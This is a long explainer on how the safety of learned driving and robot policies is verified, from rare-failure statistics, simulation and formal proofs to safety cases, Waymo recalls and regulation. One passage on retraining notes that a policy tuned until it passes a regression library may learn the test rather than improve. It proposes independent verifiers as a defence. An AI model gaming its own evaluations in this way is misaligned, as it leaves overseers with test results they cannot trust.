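The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. In physical tests, PACS, the filter that brakes a robot arm along its path, had no violations in 120 filtered attempts. That count alone is consistent with a violation rate of up to 2.5 per cent, so any stronger claim depends on the filter's calculations.

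Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this arithmetic to cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Other questions take even longer to answer:

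| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate similar to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a car 20% better than humans is better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The zero-failure test is also hard for a good car to pass. A car twice as safe as the average driver has only a 22 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

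Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot establish safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries. A large commercial fleet covers the necessary distance sooner, but it exposes the public to the risk before its crash statistics are available.

The same rule applies in factories and hospitals. Performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, so a robot would need to run for three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years of continuous work, to demonstrate it by testing alone. Showing that a surgical policy injures fewer than one patient in 10,000 takes about 30,000 operations without an injury.

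All these figures assume independent trials under the conditions of actual use, so ten thousand trips down one street in good weather provide much less evidence than the formula suggests.

### Why demonstrations and ratings are not trials

A demonstration records what a person did, so even a million hours of careful human driving include no trials of the learned policy. Engineers can run an open-loop test to check whether the policy would have chosen similar actions, but small errors can still compound once the policy is in control.

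Human ratings apply to the policy's own plans, but there are too few of them to rule out rare failures. Even if people approved a policy's plan in every one of the 4,021 segments in Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset, the rate of bad plans in such scenes could still be one in 1,340. Raters also make mistakes. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and found that researchers usually treat human judgement as the reference and seldom report its error rate. Collecting more ratings averages out careless mistakes but not shared ones. If a video clip doesn't show that a car is going slightly too fast to stop, nearly every rater will miss it.

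Supervised test drives come closer, because the policy is driving. But when the supervisor takes over, the trial ends before anyone can see whether the car would have crashed. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers analyse each takeover afterwards to estimate whether it would have. The distance driven without a crash also reflects the safety of the car and its supervisor together.

### Making rare events common

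Simulation lets engineers create dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road. *Importance sampling* then corrects the result for the exaggeration. Let p(x) be the probability of a scenario x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. Then

crash rate = E_q[1(crash) × p(x)/q(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σ 1(crash in xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where 1(crash) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise, and E_q is the average over test scenarios.

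Suppose a child steps out on one trip in 100,000 and the car hits the child in a tenth of those cases, so the true rate is one collision per million trips. The simulator instead makes a child step out on every second trip, so each collision gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. A thousand simulated trips produce about 50 collisions. Adding up their weights and dividing by 1,000 gives the true rate of one in a million. Estimating that rate to within 30 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence, takes about 600 such trips, compared with 30 million ordinary ones.

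Every scenario that could cause a crash must have some chance of occurring in the test, or the estimate will miss it. Long drives also make the estimate less reliable, because each run's weight is the product of a ratio for every manoeuvre by every simulated driver. If each of 100 manoeuvres becomes 10 per cent more or less likely, weights can range from less than 0.0001 to more than 10,000, and a few runs dominate the estimate.

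*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by changing the traffic as little as possible. The simulated drivers behave normally until a crash becomes possible. A neural network then sets the probability that one nearby vehicle performs a dangerous manoeuvre. The network trains only on these critical moments, which is why the method is called "dense". In a separate task that aimed only to cause crashes, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which kept them all, failed to learn that task.

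The table shows how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate within 30 per cent.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
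| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

Feng and colleagues checked the weighting on the short highway by also simulating 234 million runs in ordinary traffic. The two estimates agreed, including for different types and severities of crash. On the tracks, a real Lincoln drove among virtual vehicles, so crashes with them caused no damage. The comparisons with the 25 million ordinary track tests are based on calculation, because nobody ran those tests.

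*Adversarial scenario search* looks for failures without using the weights. In the crash-causing task, a program controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car under test and earned 20 points each time that car crashed. In one case, three of the vehicles surrounded the car together. Such a search helps engineers find defects, but three real drivers may almost never act together in that way. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out that scenarios chosen to expose failures don't directly show how often those failures occur in operation.

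### Errors that more simulation cannot remove

An importance-sampling estimate is only as accurate as p(x). If children actually step out on one trip in 20,000, the estimate in the example is five times too low, and a billion more simulated trips would reduce its random error without correcting it. In this literature, *unbiased* means that the weighted result matches the traffic model on average, even if the model is wrong. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a simulator built to estimate crash rates, says that the accuracy of these estimates depends on how representative the simulated traffic is. Feng and colleagues modelled road layouts and the movements of other vehicles, and left weather and other conditions to later work. Their speed-ups therefore don't apply to a child behind a van until somebody builds and checks a model of that event.

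The simulated sensors and vehicle can be wrong too. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured the effect with a small model car that had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles indoors. They tested both an imitation policy trained on 50 recorded laps and a modular system with separate perception, planning and control. In the "mixed reality" tests, the real car drove while software inserted virtual objects into its sensor data.

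| System and course | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality | Failures in reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation policy, difficult obstacles | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Imitation policy, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, difficult obstacles | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator overestimated real performance in some cases and underestimated it in others, even for the same imitation policy. When the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight real runs, so perception had caused its failures. These small samples from a model car don't provide a correction factor for full-sized vehicles, but they show that a system with no failures in simulation can still fail often in real runs.

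Few studies of the gap between simulation and reality measure the differences that matter most to safety. Of the 235 studies in the review by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 107 compared sensor data or perception and only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions or near misses. The review recommends running the same scenarios in simulation and reality, then counting separately the failures that occur only in simulation and those that occur only in reality. The first kind wastes engineering time, while the second can leave a dangerous fault in the car if testers rely on the simulation.

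Paired tests can also correct a simulated estimate. Wan and colleagues describe SureSim, a method that runs a small number of real trials alongside simulated ones and shifts the simulated result by the average difference between the two. This works well for a robot that drops one box in ten. But if a failure happens once in a million trips, a thousand real trips will almost certainly include no failures to calculate the correction from.

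### Proofs about neural networks

*Formal verification* covers every input in a region rather than just a sample of them. Given a network f, a region X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, a program tries to prove that f(x) is in Y for every x in X. It may succeed, find a counterexample or run out of time.

Suppose a tiny network takes one input x between 0 and 1, computes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 0.5), and outputs a − b. Engineers want to prove that the output is never negative. A quick method bounds a and b separately. Since a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.5, this method places the output between −0.5 and 1, which doesn't rule out a negative output. Splitting the input range at 0.5 completes the proof, because the output is x below 0.5, where b is zero, and exactly 0.5 above it.

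Each network unit with a bend like the one in b can double the number of cases to check. With 300 undecided units, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, so practical tools use tighter bounds to avoid checking most of them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual contest between such tools. Eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems.

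How much a verification tool can prove depends on the range of inputs it must cover as well as on the network. ACAS Xu, an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system and a classic test problem, uses networks with 300 hidden units and five inputs, including the distance and speed of another aircraft. With so few inputs, a proof can cover a large, meaningful range of situations, such as all those where the other aircraft is beyond a certain distance. Tools can also handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, but usually only for tiny changes to one picture.

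Suppose a tool proves that a network will still detect a child in one particular photograph if the brightness of every pixel changes by any amount up to one part in 255. The proof covers more images than anyone could test, but they all look the same to a person. It doesn't cover images of the same child standing a metre to the left, wearing a raincoat, or half hidden by a van.

It is much harder to state "no pedestrian is hit" in terms of camera pixels. The region X would have to include every image the camera could produce with a pedestrian nearby, and a formula that picked out exactly those images would be a perfect pedestrian detector. The proof would also need a model of how the images change as the car moves, because a collision results from a series of actions.

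Engineers therefore often prove properties of the safety filter, whose inputs are distances and speeds, and treat perception errors separately. Wan and colleagues describe a method that combines the two by adding a bound on the error of a learned perception system. The bound holds with high probability, and only in conditions close to the training data.

### Which checks give guarantees

The word "verifier" covers both proofs and opinions in robotics. Wan and colleagues include everything from mathematical certificates to a policy's confidence in its own actions. The main types differ in what a good result establishes:

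| Check | What a good result establishes | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barrier certificate | The machine stays in the safe set, whatever the policy proposes | The model of the machine is right and the certificate is valid |
| Reachability check | The plans analysed cannot reach an obstacle | Bounds on movement and sensing errors hold |
| Calibrated prediction | The true outcome falls within a margin in, say, 95% of cases | New cases come from the same pool as the calibration cases |
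| Temporal-logic score | One run obeyed a written rule, and by how much | The positions and times are accurate |
| Goal check | The final state meets a written test | The test captures the task |
| Human or learned rating | The judge approved of the behaviour | The judge recognises the danger |
| Policy's own confidence | The behaviour looks familiar to the policy | Familiar behaviour is also safe |

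Only the first two can rule out a violation in advance, and even a barrier certificate may not do so. If a neural network approximates the barrier function, the proof for the exact function does not automatically apply to the network, so someone must check that the network satisfies the required condition. According to Wan and colleagues, the experiments behind one prominent method omitted this check.

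Calibrated prediction gives a guarantee weaker than a proof but stronger than a test score. *Conformal prediction*, the usual technique, runs a predictor on cases with known outcomes, records its errors and uses, for example, the 95th percentile of those errors as a margin for later predictions. The guarantee is an average over all cases, so every case in which a child steps into the road could fall in the 5 per cent outside the margin. Reducing the permitted error rate to one in a million takes about a million calibration cases, so, as with ordinary testing, rarer failures require more data.

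Scores are easy to produce and available at every moment, which makes them useful for training and for choosing between policies. Wan and colleagues found that the easier a judgement is to produce and the more often it is made, the weaker the evidence behind it tends to be. They also consistently found, across benchmarks that check safety separately from success, that policies that complete more tasks are not safer, so a success rate can't replace a safety measurement.

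### Combining the evidence in a safety case

No single test or proof covers the whole machine, so a safety case divides the overall claim into smaller ones that engineers can support separately. Suppose recorded drives show that once every 200,000 kilometres, a child steps out ahead of the car but far enough away for it to stop. A verified filter brakes in time whenever the detector reports the child. If the detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 of these children, the car hits a child it could have avoided less than once every 200 million kilometres.

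Demonstrating that rate by driving would take 600 million kilometres without such a collision. Demonstrating the detector's miss rate takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss, which engineers can stage on a track with dummies. But the separate claims support the overall rate only if the dummies are as hard to detect as real children, the recorded drives reflect the streets where the car will operate, and the brakes perform as the filter assumes. For example, if most children step out at dusk, when the detector is weakest, a miss rate measured at noon will understate the risk.

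Three standards help structure this work for cars. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, and lists topics the case must address. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular road tests. ISO 21448 complements ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, by covering hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a detector failing to recognise a child in a costume. Engineers search for the conditions that trigger such hazards, reduce the known hazards, and gather evidence that few unknown ones remain.

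ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies both kinds of safety work to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the learned component, the choice and quality of training data, testing, and monitoring after release. In the example, engineers could use it when checking whether the training and test data contain enough partly hidden children, and use ISO 21448 when looking for other things that could hide a child.

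A safety case must justify its use of simulation separately. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues cite United Nations guidelines that recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any extension to other conditions. They also note that Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating body, permits idealised perception in its virtual-testing protocol. A good result under that protocol can support claims about the car's steering and braking, but not about whether its camera will detect a child.

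### Evidence after retraining

A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so new feedback about one situation can change its behaviour in others. The robot arm tuned to open the correct drawer, for example, also opened the wrong one more often. If engineers retrain a car on corrections from roundabouts, its braking behind parked vans may change.

Strictly, the zero-failure count starts again whenever the policy changes. The 275 million failure-free miles apply only to the old policy, and a car that receives new software every month would never complete them. Developers can argue that the new version is similar enough for some of the old evidence to count, but they have to support that argument.

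Engineers usually check a new version by *regression testing*. They keep a library of scenarios, run the old and new versions on all of them, and investigate every case that used to pass and now fails. This catches many errors with little effort, and comparing both versions on identical scenes reveals small changes that separate test drives would miss. But if retraining introduces a failure that affects one scene in a million, a library of 10,000 randomly chosen scenes has only about a 1 per cent chance of including an affected scene. Adding dangerous scenes improves the odds of catching failures involving hazards that engineers already know about.

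The library also becomes less useful as developers use it. If they train on its failures, or keep adjusting the policy until it passes, a pass is partly a sign that the policy has learned the test. Wan and colleagues propose scoring each new version with a group of verifiers that played no part in its training. If the training score rises and the independent scores don't, the policy probably hasn't improved.

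Statistical guarantees can also stop holding after retraining, because the new policy creates situations unlike the calibration cases. Wan and colleagues conclude that conformal failure detection holds for a frozen policy but weakens when training targets the detector. By the same reasoning, engineers would have to recalculate SureSim's correction after retraining.

Testing everything again after each update is safe but slow, so Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues call for methods that identify which evidence a change affects. They suggest judging these methods by how much physical testing they save and how many important changes they miss. In medicine, regulators can approve some planned software changes in advance, which also requires developers to decide what each change could affect.

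After a policy is retrained, evidence about separate, unchanged parts is the easiest to reuse. A safety proof for a filter covers any policy, so it still holds if the filter, sensors, brakes and operating conditions stay the same. But the new policy may drive faster past parked vans and require the filter to intervene ten times as often. If the detector misses the same share of children as before, collisions would also rise tenfold.

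## Self-driving cars on public roads

A robotaxi company sends each software update to its whole fleet, so a mistake in one version can appear in thousands of cars within days. Waymo, Tesla, Mobileye, Wayve and Nvidia all rely on learned driving behavior, but they differ in what can override it.

### How five companies check learned driving

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the large learned model at the centre of Waymo's system. A fast part of the model combines camera, lidar and radar data, while a slower part, trained on images and language, interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do, proposes paths for the car and outputs signals for validating those paths. The model also outputs explicit objects and lanes, so other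 software can check a path against them. When a scene is unclear, the car can send a question to a remote employee, who gives advice but doesn't steer.

Tesla relies more heavily on a single network. According to its 2024 release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, a network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. In customers' cars, the main independent check is the driver, who has to supervise constantly, which people do badly when errors are rare.

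Mobileye combines several learned and hand-built parts and uses its RSS rules to limit what the driving policy may do. It also describes a primary–guardian–fallback arrangement. The primary system produces an answer, such as where the lane runs; the guardian checks whether that answer is acceptable; and the fallback supplies another if it isn't. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three fail. If each fails once in 1,000 cases, independently of the others, the combination fails about three times in a million.

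Nvidia runs two driving systems side by side in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which it presented in January 2026. A learned system does most of the driving, and a conventional one provides safety limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that an evaluator lets the learned system drive when confidence is high and otherwise switches to the simpler, conventional one. This works only if the evaluator detects that a situation is unfamiliar. The familiarity measure in Borquez and Fisac's racing tests, for example, could not detect a slippery track.

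Wayve, a British company, trains a single network to turn sensor data into a driving plan and licenses it to carmakers. The carmaker can then do part of the safety checking. For its next driver-assistance system, Nissan plans to combine Wayve's software with its own lidar-based perception for avoiding collisions.

### The dispute over written rules

In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving software, argued for learning from human drivers. One of his examples is a car that can either drive through a large puddle or go around it in the oncoming lane. A rule against entering the oncoming lane is wrong if the road is visibly empty, and engineers can't list every such exception. A network can learn the trade-off from the way people drive.

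Waymo has published some of the best evidence that more learning helps. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh and colleagues trained models of different sizes on 500,000 hours of driving. Prediction errors fell steadily as computing power increased, and the larger models also drove better in simulation.

The improvement followed a power law, so each further gain takes a larger increase in computing power. For example, if the error fell with the tenth root of computing power, halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much computing power. The errors are also averages, so they are a poor measure of performance in a situation that makes up a millionth of the data.

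Amnon Shashua, who co-founded Mobileye, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, its chief technology officer, raise a different objection, that imitation favours common behaviour over correct behaviour. Many drivers roll through stop signs, so a policy that predicts human driving accurately will do so too. Supporters of learning can reply that developers can remove those clips from the data or penalise the behaviour during reinforcement learning. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz regard this as still writing rules, but earlier in the process.

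Explicit checks depend on perception, so a rule against driving into construction zones has no effect if the software doesn't recognise one. Strict rules can also leave a car stuck behind a broken-down lorry if passing it would mean crossing a solid line. Most of the companies use both learned driving and explicit checks. Waymo's crash record comes from a system with learned driving and separate validation, so it doesn't show how much either contributes.

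### School buses

Five Waymo recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 concern situations that drivers meet only occasionally. Such a recall usually means a software update or a restriction on where the cars may drive, and the cars stay in service.

| Filed | Vehicles | Situation | What the car did | First remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped school bus | Moved off while the bus's lights were flashing | Software update |
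| May 2026 | 3,791 | Flooded, faster road | Detected the water but slowed instead of stopping | Avoiding places and times with a flood risk |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway construction zone | Entered the zone and drove at speed | Software update and more remote help |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Closed freeway lane | Entered the lane and kept driving | No freeway driving |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Officer directing traffic | Did not stay stopped for hand signals | Software update |

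The school bus problem became public when a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a bus while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025, titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the system sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way, past the flashing lights.

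The cars had therefore responded to the bus, but their software gave avoiding an obstruction priority over staying still for a school bus. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November to remove that priority. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The filing doesn't link the fault to demonstrations, ratings or any other learning from people.

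This failure supports the case for explicit checks, because a separate rule that held the car still while the stop arm was out would have prevented it, provided the software kept detecting the arm. Regression tests also need to cover combinations of features, since the older feature caused this behaviour only after the prediction method changed.

Waymo said the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. But the Austin school district recorded another violation on 1 December, two weeks after the last car received the update, according to CBT News's *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, and Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked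 the company whether it would.

At least one later incident had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

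Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The board doesn't suggest that Waymo's car had learned from such behaviour, but a recording of that street would have contained five examples of the kind of common mistake that Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz warn about.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether a software fix for school bus safety violations was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, and a query is not a finding that the fix failed, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had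 received no citations since March.

The fix may have had some effect even though most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update, whereas nearly a year had passed since. If the monthly rate had fallen by two-thirds, nine months of school could still have produced more incidents than the first two months did. But the update was supposed to stop the behaviour, and cars continued to pass buses after it, whatever the cause.

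### Closed freeway lanes and police signals

Waymo issued its freeway recall after its cars entered construction zones 13 times. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six of these incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, when cars drove past signs saying the entrance ramps were closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about planned closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

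Waymo said its cars entered construction zones in the Bay Area because the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. An independent rule against entering construction zones could have helped with the first problem but not the second. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, started updating the cars on 16 June and began to return them to freeways on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one.

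Waymo cars kept entering closed lanes in the autumn. Waymo's November recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In one, on 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police officers running a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold back the traffic behind them.

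California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said that earlier corrective actions had not prevented further entries (Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The restriction covers Waymo's permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026)). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide.

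On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from this problem and was still working on a permanent remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The second followed a collision at an intersection, where a car had been following an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. This suggests that the software didn't retain the last instruction once the officer was out of sight, though Waymo's public account isn't that detailed. The update for this problem had reached all the cars by 6 November.

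In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes driving into a traffic break. He had never heard of one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car because that seemed obvious. He argues that driving is partly social behaviour and that written rules cover only some of it. This is a good argument for learning from people, since nearly every human driver behind a traffic break demonstrates the right response. But a fleet records few traffic breaks, and once engineers know about them, they could easily write a rule against overtaking a police car with its lights on.

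The flood recall shows that better detection isn't always enough. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept driving. Within the day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, as it explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Such restrictions are a crude remedy, but they work immediately and don't depend on the software recognising the hazard.

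### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, at least on the kinds of street where most of the data comes from. The company says they have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues explain the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025). Using the reports that companies must send to NHTSA, they counted every crash that involved a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel, whoever caused it. For the human rate, they used police records from the same cities and adjusted them for the areas where Waymo drives most and for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

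The study found 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 39 to 99 per cent. The interval is wide because such crashes are rare, and it would narrow with more miles. Suppose the fleet had two serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 40. The reduction would be 95 per cent, with an interval of roughly 82 to 99 per cent if the human rate were known exactly.

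Waymo employees carried out the study and chose the benchmark, although the crash reports are public. The adjustment for unreported crashes is an estimate, and a smaller adjustment would make human drivers look better. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment, so beating it doesn't show that a robotaxi drives better than a sober person in a new car. The benchmark covers only surface streets, but the construction-zone entries happened on freeways. The study's 56.7 million miles are about a fifth of the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated was needed to test the death rate, even with no deaths.

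Comparing insurance claims avoids some of these objections, because insurers investigate who was liable. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found that over 25.3 million miles Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with human drivers in recent car models only, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. Waymo was involved in this study too, but the choice of benchmark seems unlikely to explain a difference this large.

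Raw crash counts are less useful. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) puts the national total since 2021 at 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. These figures cover all companies and don't show how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance. Tesla's published comparisons for customers' cars have a different problem because they measure the software and a supervising driver together.

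In January 2026, a Waymo car hit and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to Waymo, the child ran out from behind a tall vehicle, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo estimated from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Even if that is right, a careful driver might have been going more slowly past a school at drop-off time. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), and is examining whether the car was cautious enough.

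### How a safer fleet can keep making the same mistake

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still repeatedly pass stopped school buses illegally, because the crash rate is an average over all driving. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and a fleet has 0.8. The fleet meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles and illegally passes one in 50, which makes four violations per million miles. If one violation in 10,000 injures a child, these violations add only 0.0004 injury crashes per million miles, which barely changes the average. At 3 million miles a week, the fleet would still illegally pass 12 school buses a week.

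Most of the incidents behind these recalls don't appear in crash statistics. None of the entries into closed lanes ended in a collision, so they didn't affect Waymo's crash rate. They still endanger construction crews, who wouldn't expect a car behind the cones, and a single entry at the wrong moment could kill several people.

Cars that run identical software also tend to fail in groups. Seven Waymo cars entered Bay Area construction lanes on the same day. Seven human drivers would probably not all have misread the cones, because they differ in experience and attention. Grouped failures make statistical estimates less reliable if they treat each trip as independent. The benefit of identical software is that one update can correct every car, but only if the engineers have found all the causes. Waymo updated its fleet's handling of school buses in 12 days.

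The problem becomes more urgent as fleets grow. NHTSA estimated Waymo's fleet at 2,000 vehicles in October 2025, and the recalls 13 months later covered more than twice as many. If the failure rate per mile and the distance each car drives stay the same, doubling the fleet doubles the number of incidents. A company with a growing fleet therefore has to keep lowering its failure rate in each uncommon situation to prevent the number of incidents there from rising.

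### What regulators require

The United Nations sets vehicle rules that many countries in Europe and Asia adopt. Its Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's attention. In January 2026, the UN's working party on automated vehicles approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. If the forum adopts it then, it will take effect in January 2027 at the earliest under the treaty's timetable.

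The draft requires a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring after release. The system should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The requirements concern how the car behaves and how the company manages risk, so a manufacturer may use learned software but has to produce the same evidence for it as for other software.

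Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar standard, the "careful and competent" human driver. This is a more demanding standard than the average driver used in Waymo's crash comparisons. An authorised company must be legally responsible for how each self-driving car drives. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

US federal law doesn't require vehicles to be approved before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. NHTSA collects crash reports, investigates possible defects and can order a recall. It therefore tends to examine learned software after something has gone wrong on the road.

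California requires permits, and the DMV tightened its rules in April 2026. A company must test first with a safety driver and then without one, covering at least 50,000 miles in each phase for ordinary cars. It must also submit a safety case for the hardware, software and operations (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Meeting the mileage minimum does not prove that a car is safe, because a failure that never occurred in 50,000 miles could still happen once every 17,000 miles.

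The new rules also no longer require companies to report every time the self-driving system switches off or a test driver takes over. Instead, companies report system failures, cars that get stuck in a traffic lane and, during testing, hard braking on faster roads. This change should make the reports more informative, because the reasons for a takeover are often unclear. But it also removes a public record of when human supervisors disagreed with the software.

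Police officers can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice goes to the manufacturer, which must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent. The DMV can also restrict a fleet's size, area, road types, hours or weather conditions. The California State Assembly paper explains that under the 2018 rules, the DMV's only formal penalty was to suspend or revoke a permit, which it seldom did.

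The DMV used this new power to impose the freeway ban, which covers the kind of road where the failures occurred and lets Waymo's street service continue. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. The DMV has not said how many successful encounters would be enough or when it will decide. Meanwhile, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained drivers at the wheel.

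## Factory robots working near people

Unlike cars, most industrial robots work behind fences that separate them from people. Opening the gate trips a switch that stops the arm, and the switch and its circuit must meet a set integrity level. The switch works the same way whatever the robot's program does, so engineers can teach the arm almost anything. If a policy learned from demonstrations swings the gripper the wrong way at full speed, it breaks the gripper, but no one is inside the fence to be hurt. Anyone who goes inside the fence to teach the robot relies on a speed limit of 250 millimetres per second.

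A safety fence around a robot also keeps out workers who need to load parts or do a step the robot can't. Without a fence, the controls have to detect where people are and react many times a second. A learned policy makes this harder because it may take a different path for every part. Engineers can't check its path in advance for places where the arm could trap a hand against the table, as they can with a fixed path.

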